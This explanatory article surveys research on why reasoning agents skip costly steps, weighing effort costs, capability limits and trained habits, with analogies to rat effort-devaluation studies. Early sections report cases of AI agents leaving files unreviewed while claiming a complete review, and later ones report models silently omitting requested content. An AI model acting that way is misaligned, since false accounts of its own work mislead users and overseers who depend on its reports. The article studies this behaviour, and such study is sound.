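# Effort-saving and inability in reasoning agents: when a model skips a costly step, and how to tell why

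## Effort, cost and ability in a reasoning agent

A reasoning agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in steps before it answers. Some steps are text that the model writes, and others are actions, such as opening a file or running code. These agents sometimes skip steps that a task needs. The agent may be unable to do them, which is the obvious explanation, or it may be holding back effort, using its effort sensibly, or following a habit it acquired in training.

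Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports an example that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave to Fortune magazine. In this account, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check each of 80 files, note the problems and repair those it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11 of them.

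The story is third-hand, passed from an unnamed user to Russell to a reporter, and it concerns a single run. A controlled experiment has since found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough to fit in every model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file untouched. The best performer, Claude Fable 5, touched every file in 47 runs out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 40.

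In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent misled the user in its final response, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the skipped files. Skipping work and misreporting it are separate failures, since an agent can skip files and admit it, as agents did in 13.3% of all runs. The skipped work needs explaining first.

### What an agent spends

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the trace as carrying the computation's state from one cycle to the next, so a longer trace lets the model do more computation. The paper also warns that the trace, read as English, does not faithfully explain the process behind it. If an agent writes that the remaining files look similar and then stops, that sentence is therefore only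 weak evidence of why it stopped.

Developers shape this behaviour largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore also shapes where the model stops, and developers can influence this directly with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer answers.

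Effort means the reasoning tokens, tool calls or other steps an agent spends on a task. Providers now offer it as a setting, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects some figures on its effects. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. GLM-5.3 went from 31.4% to 34.5% on a coding benchmark with about 50% more tokens. The return to effort is the gain in the chance of success from one more unit of effort. It was positive in both cases, but the gains required many more tokens.

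Counting tokens is a natural but misleading way to measure effort, partly because counts from different models aren't comparable. On *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116.2k tokens and got 21.5% of the answers right, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B used 26.2k tokens and got 67.5%. The small model used over four times as many tokens, but that doesn't usefully mean it made four times the effort.

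Within one model, hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so length and failure are correlated without either causing the other. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.58 between token count and accuracy on puzzles and attributed it mainly to puzzle difficulty. The paper's measure of reasoning efficiency, which corrects for trace size, had almost no correlation with token count (r = −0.05).

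Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 answers per question from eight model variants on four mathematics and science benchmarks, sorted the answers into five bins by length, and compared accuracy across the bins. The mean correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. Each correlation was calculated from only five points, so the individual values are not very reliable, but all the positive ones came from a single variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low-effort setting. Perhaps extra tokens help only when a model has written little, though the smaller GPT-OSS model at the same setting showed no such effect.

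Chen and colleagues instead look inside the model. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional guess at the next token after every layer. If the guess settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers, Chen and colleagues count the token as "deep-thinking". The share of such tokens correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. A correlation with accuracy also cannot show that the measure captures effort rather than competence.

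Counting tool calls is no more reliable, since a single command can print one file or a hundred. Smyth and colleagues therefore looked for lines of text that had reached the model rather than relying on the commands it had issued. Step counts are most reliable when used to compare runs of the same model on the same task, with one thing changed.

### A simple model of stopping

Suppose an agent chooses how many steps, n, to spend on a task. Let R be the reward for success and p(n) the chance of success after n steps. Let c be the effort cost, a quantity that lowers the value of an option to the agent as the option demands more effort. The agent picks the n that maximises

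R × p(n) − c × n

The agent should take another step as long as the gain from that step, R × [p(n + 1) − p(n)], is greater than its cost, c. If each step helps less than the one before, the agent should stop before the first step that fails this test.

The cost c is the agent's, not that of the user who pays for the tokens. A provider's computing bill affects the model's choices only if training or an instruction makes it do so. R likewise reflects what training rewarded, which may differ from what the user wanted. The formula describes behaviour, so neither R nor c needs to exist as a number inside the model. Doubling both changes no choice, so c is not easily inferred from behaviour alone.

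An agent that stops early may have reached a capability limit, where p(n), its chance of success after n steps, stays low however large n is, and more steps would be wasted. It may instead put a high penalty, c, on each step and hold back effort even though p(n) would go on rising. Or it may stop because p(n) has levelled off and further steps are no longer worth the effort. The last two agents follow the same rule and differ only in degree, depending on whether the next step would still have raised the chance of success appreciably.

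The remaining possibility is that the model has learned a habit of stopping or skipping steps without weighing the present costs and rewards, so n does not depend on R or c. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that developers push models to be concise to contain costs, and that models pushed too far do less than users ask without saying so. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, likewise pointed to training that favours solutions with little computation. Both remarks suggest a habit, but they fit equally well with training that gives the model a high c.

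Suppose one of the 80 files contains a defect and every file is equally likely to be the one. Each file opened then adds 1/80 to the chance of finding it, so an agent with a constant c should open all 80 or none. Stopping at 11 makes sense for a maximiser only if later files are worth less to it than earlier ones. They would be if the agent took the files to be much alike, or if training had rewarded reports that look complete, because a sample of 11 may be enough to write one. The agent could also stop at 11 because it has a habit of stopping after a dozen or so calls, or because it cannot keep track of a long list, which is a capability limit that a large context window does not remove.

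In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They test the model on each part of a task separately, then calculate from the results how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. They score its actual performance on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the calculated performance. A weak model can therefore fail a task and still score 1, if it performs as well as its abilities allow.

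A score below 1 suggests that the model can do the parts of the task, but it may still be unable to combine them. The score also doesn't rule out high cost, sensible stopping or habit. Another test by Everitt and colleagues counts how many measurements a model takes before it commits to an estimate. They concede that a model stuck in a loop of repeated output would look persistent on this test, so the count can't be used to distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

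### Effort devaluation in rats

Psychologists had to separate unwillingness from inability in animals long before reasoning models existed. Salamone et al. (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, trained rats in a T-shaped maze with four food pellets in one arm and two in the other. For some rats, a 44 cm barrier stood between them and the four pellets; the others had free access to both arms. The researchers then injected a toxin into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, to deplete its dopamine, a chemical messenger. Morita and Kato (2018), in *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices*, put the remaining dopamine at 20% to 24% of the level in control animals.

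After the injection, rats that faced the barrier chose the four-pellet arm less often. Rats without a barrier went on choosing as before, so the depleted animals could still tell four pellets from two and still preferred four. But they may no longer have been able to climb the barrier.

Cousins et al. (1996), in *Nucleus-Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Alter Relative Response Allocation*, checked this with a separate group for which the unobstructed arm was empty, so that climbing was the only way to eat. These rats still climbed, and depletion only modestly reduced their choices of the barrier arm. The reduction was gone by the second week. Rats that could get two pellets without climbing kept avoiding the barrier for all three weeks. Cousins et al. conclude that depletion neither made the animals unable to climb nor limited how often they could.

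Such shifts can be large. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, every rat chose the high-effort arm on more than 75% of trials before surgery. At the start of testing after surgery, the four lesioned groups, which included rats with cortical damage and rats with dopamine loss, chose it on fewer than 20%.

In the formula, success is certain in any arm that holds food, and the barrier adds a cost. If every pellet is worth the same, a depleted rat behaves as though avoiding the climb is worth more than two pellets, because it gives up two extra pellets to avoid it, but less than four, because it climbs for four when there is no other food. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, describe a further check in mice. When both arms had a barrier, the dopamine-blocking drug haloperidol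 did not alter choice, as one would expect when both arms require the same effort.

This fall in an outcome's value to the agent because of the effort needed to reach it is called effort devaluation, or effort discounting in psychology. The maze results are strong evidence against inability. They are less secure evidence for a separate penalty for effort, because Morita and Kato reproduced the main results in a learning model that has no such penalty. In their simulation, the barrier is one more stage between the choice and the food. Learned values fade a little at every time step, and dopamine loss weakens the learning that restores them, so the longer route loses value for both reasons. To reproduce the animals' return to climbing when the other arm was empty, Morita and Kato had to add the assumption that signals of obtained reward grow stronger after dopamine depletion. The simpler explanation,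 a separate penalty for effort, therefore keeps some advantage.

The analogy with reasoning is also limited. In a lever-pressing version of the choice that Salamone and colleagues review, dopamine-blocking drugs changed how rats discounted physical effort but not cognitive effort. Only the design of the experiment, and not the biology, carries over to language models.

Effort devaluation differs from outcome devaluation, which is psychologists' test for habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with a drug that causes sickness, away from the lever, until the rat would refuse them. When the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, it presses less if it was pressing for the food and keeps pressing if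 it was acting from habit. This procedure changes R, whereas the barrier changes the work needed to get the food. A learned habit in a language model should similarly appear as effort that stays the same when the reward for it changes.

Feeding rats beforehand and depleting their dopamine affect behaviour differently. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (1998), a review from Salamone's laboratory, compares the two on schedules that required 1, 4, 16 or 64 presses per reward. Prior feeding, which makes food worth less to the rats, cut pressing by about 50–60% on all four schedules. Dopamine depletion had no effect when one press was enough, but reduced pressing more as the requirement rose. When rats could also eat plain chow for free, prior feeding reduced both pressing and chow eating, while blocking or depleting dopamine reduced pressing and increased chow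 eating.

Long practice does not guarantee a habit either. In experiments from Bouton's laboratory, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets during a tone. Rats that had earned food in only about half the tones still pressed less after 66 sessions once the pellets had made them ill. Rats that could earn food in every tone kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

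## The view that shorter reasoning marks a limit of ability

Some reasoning traces may be short only because the model has reached the limit of its ability. The best evidence comes from puzzles that researchers can enlarge step by step without changing the rules, while measuring how accuracy and trace length change together.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known study of this kind. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, each with a size, N, that the researchers could increase.

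In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty square, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver takes apart stacks of N blocks and rebuilds them in a set order, and the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

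The researchers worked mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, because they could read those models' traces. They compared Claude with its thinking mode on and off, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long trace. They also ran a smaller relative of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. Each model had 25 attempts at every size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator played out each answer move by move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

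On the smallest puzzles, the models without a long reasoning trace did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on larger ones every model's accuracy fell to roughly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

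The reasoning models at first used more thinking tokens as the puzzles got larger. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to use fewer, although most runs were far below their token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mild in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

A fall in tokens alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, but the researchers also let models try a puzzle repeatedly. They gave the reasoning and non-reasoning versions the same total number of tokens and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the hardest puzzles, neither version succeeded, whatever the total. A model that could do the task but usually stopped too soon should have succeeded occasionally.

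They also searched Claude's traces for complete candidate solutions and checked each one. On easy puzzles, a correct solution tended to appear early, before the model went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, correct solutions came late, after many wrong ones, so the later reasoning was useful. On puzzles past the collapse, the traces contained no correct solutions, so the model was not finding the answer and then failing to report it.

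River Crossing gives perhaps the clearest sign of inability. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in eleven moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move around the fourth. The same model could make 100 correct moves in a row on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. A model that was merely avoiding long answers would have little reason to fail on an eleven-move answer but persist through a hundred moves elsewhere. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the failure would reflect a gap in what the model has learned rather than a general limit on its reasoning.

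### When the model already has the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues added a solving procedure, written as pseudocode, to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Finding the solution should be most of the work in a puzzle, so the procedure should have helped if the models had been failing because they did not search hard enough. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

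The result is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, though Shojaee and colleagues treat the two as the same test. The Hanoi pseudocode specifies every move, so a solver who follows it never has to choose between moves. For Checker Jumping, they supplied a general search procedure that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it by hand still has to search, which is the hard part of the puzzle, and may need more steps than it would have taken to spot the pattern.

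Even in the Tower of Hanoi, giving the model the recipe removes only the need to plan. The model must still write out all 255 moves for eight disks, and either a limit on execution or a reluctance to write long lists could make it fail at that stage. So the test makes poor planning an unlikely cause of failure, but it doesn't show whether the model was unable or unwilling to write out the moves.

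### An earlier peak

Three months before the Apple paper, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported a rise and fall in one model's effort. The model was tested on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and every row and column has the right number. A simple program can solve it in time proportional to the number of squares, so the puzzle itself doesn't become disproportionately hard on a large grid.

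Estermann and Wattenhofer tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. None of them solved a grid of more than 100 squares. On the puzzles that o3-mini and R1 solved, token use rose roughly linearly with the number of squares. Across all of o3-mini's attempts, including failures, token use peaked at around 100 squares and then fell. Estermann and Wattenhofer call this a possible "frustration" effect, though they did not find it in the other models.

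The drop in o3-mini's effort began at about the grid size where it stopped succeeding, which suggests a limit of ability. But at its high effort setting, the model solved larger grids than it could at low or medium, up to ten squares by ten. When it failed on one of those grids at a lower setting, it had not reached the limit of its ability, because it could solve such grids with more tokens. The 100-square barrier may still be a real limit for o3-mini at full effort, but failures below it need another explanation.

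### Falling token counts on open mathematical problems

These puzzles are artificial, and the models that failed them are now old. A newer benchmark shows something similar in stronger models on research mathematics. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding an exact formula for a constant that mathematicians know only numerically. Ten of the problems, at level 0, have known solutions. The rest were unsolved when the researchers chose them, and range from level 1, which they judged to be within reach of known techniques, to level 3, where a solution would be a major breakthrough.

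Almost every model ran at its highest reasoning setting, with one attempt per problem. Among failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101.7k tokens at level 0 and 73.9k at level 3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31.3k to 19.9k. Wang and colleagues suggest that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. The three models whose traces they could read also changed strategy more often as difficulty increased. GLM 5.1 went from 1.04 changes per thousand tokens at level 0 to 3.00 at level 3.

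However, comparing only failed runs exaggerates the decline in reasoning length for Opus 4.6. The model solved three of the ten level-0 problems, in short runs averaging 43.8k tokens. Excluding these leaves the seven longer runs and raises the level-0 average from 84.3k to 101.7k. The model solved nothing at level 3, so no runs are excluded there. The decline is therefore 27% among failed runs but 12% across all runs.

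The same problem arises in reverse when researchers look only at successes, as Estermann and Wattenhofer did for their straight-line fits. Whether a run succeeds depends on the difficulty of the problem and how the model worked on it, so keeping only successes or only failures leaves a different mix of runs at each difficulty level. The average output tokens from Wang and colleagues, shown in the table, allow a fairer comparison.

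| Model | Level 0, failed runs | Level 0, all runs | Level 1, all runs | Level 3, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101.7k | 84.3k | 81.9k | 73.9k |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3k | 26.8k | 24.3k | 19.9k |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.1k | 62.8k | 63.5k | 54.8k |
| GLM 5.1 | 65.6k | 56.1k | 67.9k | 59.4k |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.9k | 59.2k | 53.7k | 64.1k |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | not given | 34.9k | 51.2k | 26.9k |

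Across all runs, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 used more tokens at level 3 than at level 0. But level 0 has only ten problems, so a few long or short runs can change its average a lot. Between levels 1 and 3, nearly every run failed, so separating runs by outcome makes little difference. Over that range, five of the six models used fewer tokens on the harder problems, and only Kimi K2.6 used more. Token use therefore does fall for most of these models, though by less than the failed runs alone suggest. The researchers set the levels by their own judgement of difficulty, and the problems differ in kind as well as in difficulty, so the trend is less clear than one from a single puzzle.

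Results on these problems also give the ability view some support that does not depend on falling token counts. GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting solved 13 of the 113 problems with an average of 37.1k tokens, while Opus 4.6 solved three with an average of 80.3k. Three of the problems GPT-5.6 Sol solved were level-2 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed to solve. Token counts from different models are not directly comparable, but it is hard to explain this gap by Opus 4.6 not trying long enough.

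In one failed trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro made several wrong guesses at the volume of a knot, wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something", and submitted a formula that it had just described as a guess. The model seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Wang and colleagues also found hints of time pressure in this trace and others, although neither the instructions nor the problem set a time limit. The trace fits a learned habit of wrapping up just as well, and traces are an unreliable guide to the process behind them.

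### The objection that models cut their lists short

Critics of the Apple study, including Opus and Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that its grading could not distinguish a model that failed from one that declined to write everything out. (The first version of this short comment, dated 10 June 2025, lists C. Opus, apparently Anthropic's model Claude Opus, as an author. The second, titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, lists only Lawsen.) The comment cites a replication on Twitter in which a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that accepts only complete lists of moves would mark this as a failure, even though the model may have known how to continue.

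If such endings were common, they could explain both the collapse and the fall in tokens without any limit of ability. Opus and Lawsen quote a single example and do not say how often it happened.

For their second piece of evidence, Opus and Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those whose accuracy had collapsed in the Apple study, as well as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy was very high, and the answers used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen admit that they ran too few trials for firm statistics. The task is also a textbook exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. A model could reproduce one from memory. Still, the result makes it hard to say that the models did not know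 how the puzzle works.

Other parts of the comment have held up less well. Opus and Lawsen estimated that the required answer outgrows the token limit at about seven or eight disks, where accuracy collapsed. Their estimate assumes that the model must repeat the whole sequence at every move, so that length grows with the square of the number of moves. The prompt in the Apple study asked for a full list of moves with each candidate solution, but each list contains each move only once. At about eight tokens a move, the figure given in the later *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), the eight-disk solution takes some 2,000 tokens, and the answer would not fill a 64,000-token budget until about 13 disks. The models failed several disks before that point, although Khan and colleagues say that it matches the reported failures.

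The comment was right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs and a boat that holds three, and the Apple study had counted failures on those impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They attribute the River Crossing change to a shift in the puzzle's structure at six pairs, which understates the problem. But the impossible cases don't explain the models' failures, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs.

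### Execution as the bottleneck

The best reply to the claim that models merely abbreviate is that their answers contain early errors. An abbreviated list of moves would be correct as far as it went, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100, a tenth of the way through. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In these runs, the models made mistakes long before length became a problem.

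This places the limit in execution rather than planning. A model may be able to state the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and even write a program that carries it out, yet be unable to work through hundreds of moves itself without a mistake. That would explain why the model still failed when it was given the algorithm, since it could already produce the algorithm itself.

A small error rate per move could cause most of the failures. If each move is independently correct with probability q, a list of m moves is entirely correct with probability q^m. Khan and colleagues point out that even with q = 0.9999, a model has only about a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. They fault the Apple study for not comparing its results with this baseline.

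We can make a rough version of the comparison using one of the study's figures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which implies a per-move accuracy q of about 0.993. Nine disks take twice as many moves, so the chance of success should be roughly 0.182 squared, or 3%, which is less than one expected success in 25 attempts. R1 did collapse at nine disks. The sudden drop may therefore reflect a constant error rate over twice as many moves. At that rate, half of all first errors in a long list would fall within about the first 104 moves, close to what the researchers saw with ten disks. Early errors are therefore evidence against the token limit as a cause, but they are also what a constant error rate would produce.

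Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, which removes randomness from the choice of each token. It still collapsed, at eight disks rather than nine, so random sampling is not the main cause. This result does not rule out the baseline, since a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

A constant error rate cannot explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. The opening moves should be no harder with more disks, so something about the larger puzzle made the model less accurate from the start. It may have had more positions to keep track of, which would be a limit of ability, or it may have checked its work less carefully, which would be reduced effort. The first explanation is supported by the results past the collapse, where models without a long trace occasionally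 got further before their first error than the reasoning models did, so extra reasoning was not reliably preventing slips.

Evidence from other models is limited but consistent with this. The later version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, adds another pair of models to the comparison, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to o4-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, without tools. It failed every nontrivial case, including five pairs with a boat that holds three, and sometimes labelled a solvable puzzle "logically impossible". When they let it run Python code, it solved the five-pair puzzle by systematic search.

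That contrast comes from a handful of conversations, but it holds the puzzle constant and changes only the means of execution. Khan and colleagues put more emphasis on another success, in which o4-mini used Python to solve a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. This version is easier than it sounds because the larger boat lets two couples cross and one couple bring it back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the solution just repeats this short pattern. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool but failed because it ran a faulty plan and did not notice the fault. A model can use tools to execute a plan, but it must still have a sound plan and be able to detect a bad one.

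A capability limit depends on both the model and the tools it can use. Models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, but some could do so easily with code. The two GPT models in the newer benchmark have together found six new results on open research problems, so we can't assume that current models would still fail at eight disks.

### What a fall in tokens can show

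When a model writes less on a harder problem and leaves most of its budget unused, it did not run out of budget or stop at a fixed length. We cannot conclude much else from the drop in length alone.

Inability explains why an agent fails, but not why it stops early. In the first section's formula, R × p(n) − c × n, if p(n) never rises above zero and the effort cost c is also zero, stopping at once and using the whole budget are equally good. A short trace requires either a positive effort cost or a habit of stopping when a problem looks a certain way. Khan and colleagues rely on the first explanation when they compare the fall in effort to a person's rational decision to drop a hopeless task. But an agent can also drop a task that is not hopeless. A later section proves that a constant effort cost is enough to make effort rise and then fall, even if more steps would still have raised the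 chance of success.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because tokens and accuracy fell at about the same puzzle sizes in the Apple study. The models may have written less because they were failing, or failed partly because they wrote less. Repeated attempts give some evidence of inability, since none succeeded on the hardest puzzles, but each attempt could have ended just as early. Cousins et al. settled a similar question about rats by leaving food only behind the barrier. The nearest equivalent for a language model is forced continuation, which makes the model reason past the point where it would have stopped.

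## The view that agents hold back effort they could spend

A model that can do each part of a large task but fails the whole task may not be using all of its ability. Everitt and colleagues designed their goal-directedness measure, introduced in the first section, to detect this without forcing the model to continue.

### A score for unused ability

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

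(actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

The return is the total reward the model earns on a task, such as the height of a tower it builds. The random return is the average return of an agent that acts at random. The full-use return is the average return of an agent that has the same abilities as the model and uses them fully.

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.6, meaning it achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. If the model were worse at measuring, so that full use of its abilities would give only 16.5 cm, the same towers would score 0.8.

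The experiments use a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model types commands to move the blocks and can reason in writing before each one. In the Information Gathering task, it must build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the heights. It can measure a block, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.4 cm. The prompt explains that repeated readings help and sets no limit on them.

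To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers ask it to estimate the height of a single block, with no limit on readings, and record its errors. They then simulate the tower task by adding an error drawn from this record to each block's true height and picking the two blocks with the highest estimates. The true height of the resulting tower is what the model would have achieved if it had measured every block as carefully as the single one. The full-use return is the average of this height over 10,000 simulations.

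The other three tasks draw on more abilities. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. Five blocks allow only 15 divisions, so checking them all is feasible. The researchers separately test how many divisions the model can list, how accurately it works out their heights and how well it picks the best. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers, while the environment randomly changes some of its actions and inserts distracting passages from Wikipedia. The Combined Task also hides the heights, so the model must measure the blocks first.

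### Too few measurements

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the others clearly fell short on at least some tasks.

Several models used their abilities fully on Cognitive Effort, so they did not simply avoid thinking. However, the prompt included a hint that the problem effectively required assessing every possible arrangement, because without such a hint the models did not reliably understand that their first guess might not be the best.

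The models cut back most visibly on measuring. Each took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and its top three readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. Measurement errors were around 1 cm, so these readings could not reliably rank the blocks. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements but would proceed for now, and it built a suboptimal tower.

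Taking fewer readings per block can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, then measured only the two that were probably tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Measuring the two short blocks again would not have helped. Everitt and colleagues reply that taking fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. The score is therefore better evidence of unused ability than the number of readings.

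How much ability went unused is open to dispute. A short online commentary, *GDM paper* (GDM stands for Google DeepMind), puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and describes the measure as mostly saturated. On that reading, the best models of early 2025 were already using nearly all their ability on these tasks. But the commentary does not break its figures down by task, and the shortfalls were largest in information gathering. The method also works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts and whose overall result can be calculated from those parts, according to the commentary, and few real jobs meet those conditions.

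The Information Gathering simulation also assumes that, after measuring, the model always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates and stacks them correctly. A model that measured carefully but then stacked the wrong block would get a lower goal-directedness score, even though it had not held back any effort.

### Encouragement and discouragement

If a model is holding back effort, encouraging it might improve its performance. Everitt and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task. They added a line to the model's instructions telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Performance improved with the encouraging line and worsened with the discouraging one, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model performed well below the level predicted from its measured abilities.

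Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a much wider range of tasks. When a prefix described the task as meaningless or the model's effort as futile, the models wrote shorter answers, and another model rated those answers lower for effort and quality. Prefixes meant to motivate, some of which promised money, had mixed effects that varied by model.

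The drop is only weak evidence that the prompt deepened an existing reluctance. The futility prefix included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to write less, and the model may simply have followed it. The mixed effect of encouragement is some evidence that the model wasn't holding back much effort, but it is not decisive. If training had made a model strongly reluctant to spend effort, a sentence in the prompt might do little to change that.

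### Omitted parts of long answers

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model on requests closer to what most users ask for than block-building. Each request specified the content or length of the answer. One asked for an explanation of several topics in quantum physics, another for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and a third for a 1,000-word essay on the economics of climate change. Each model answered each request once as written and once with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible.

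| Model | Request | Words, plain prompt | Words, detailed prompt | Missing under the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Quantum physics | 313 | 552 | Two of five topics |
| GPT-4o | List of challenges | 299 | 269 | Three of the eight items |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | About two-thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek | Quantum physics | 152 | 414 | About 70% of the expected content |
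| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

Both models left out Bell inequalities, a topic explicitly requested in the quantum prompt. GPT-4o's list stopped at the fifth challenge, with no note that it was incomplete.

The essay is the best evidence for unused ability. GPT-4o wrote 326 words from the plain prompt and 988 when pushed to write more, so it could have written a longer essay the first time. It had not misunderstood the length required, because the plain prompt already asked for 1,000 words. The list of challenges is evidence against unused ability, since GPT-4o gave a slightly shorter answer when told to write more.

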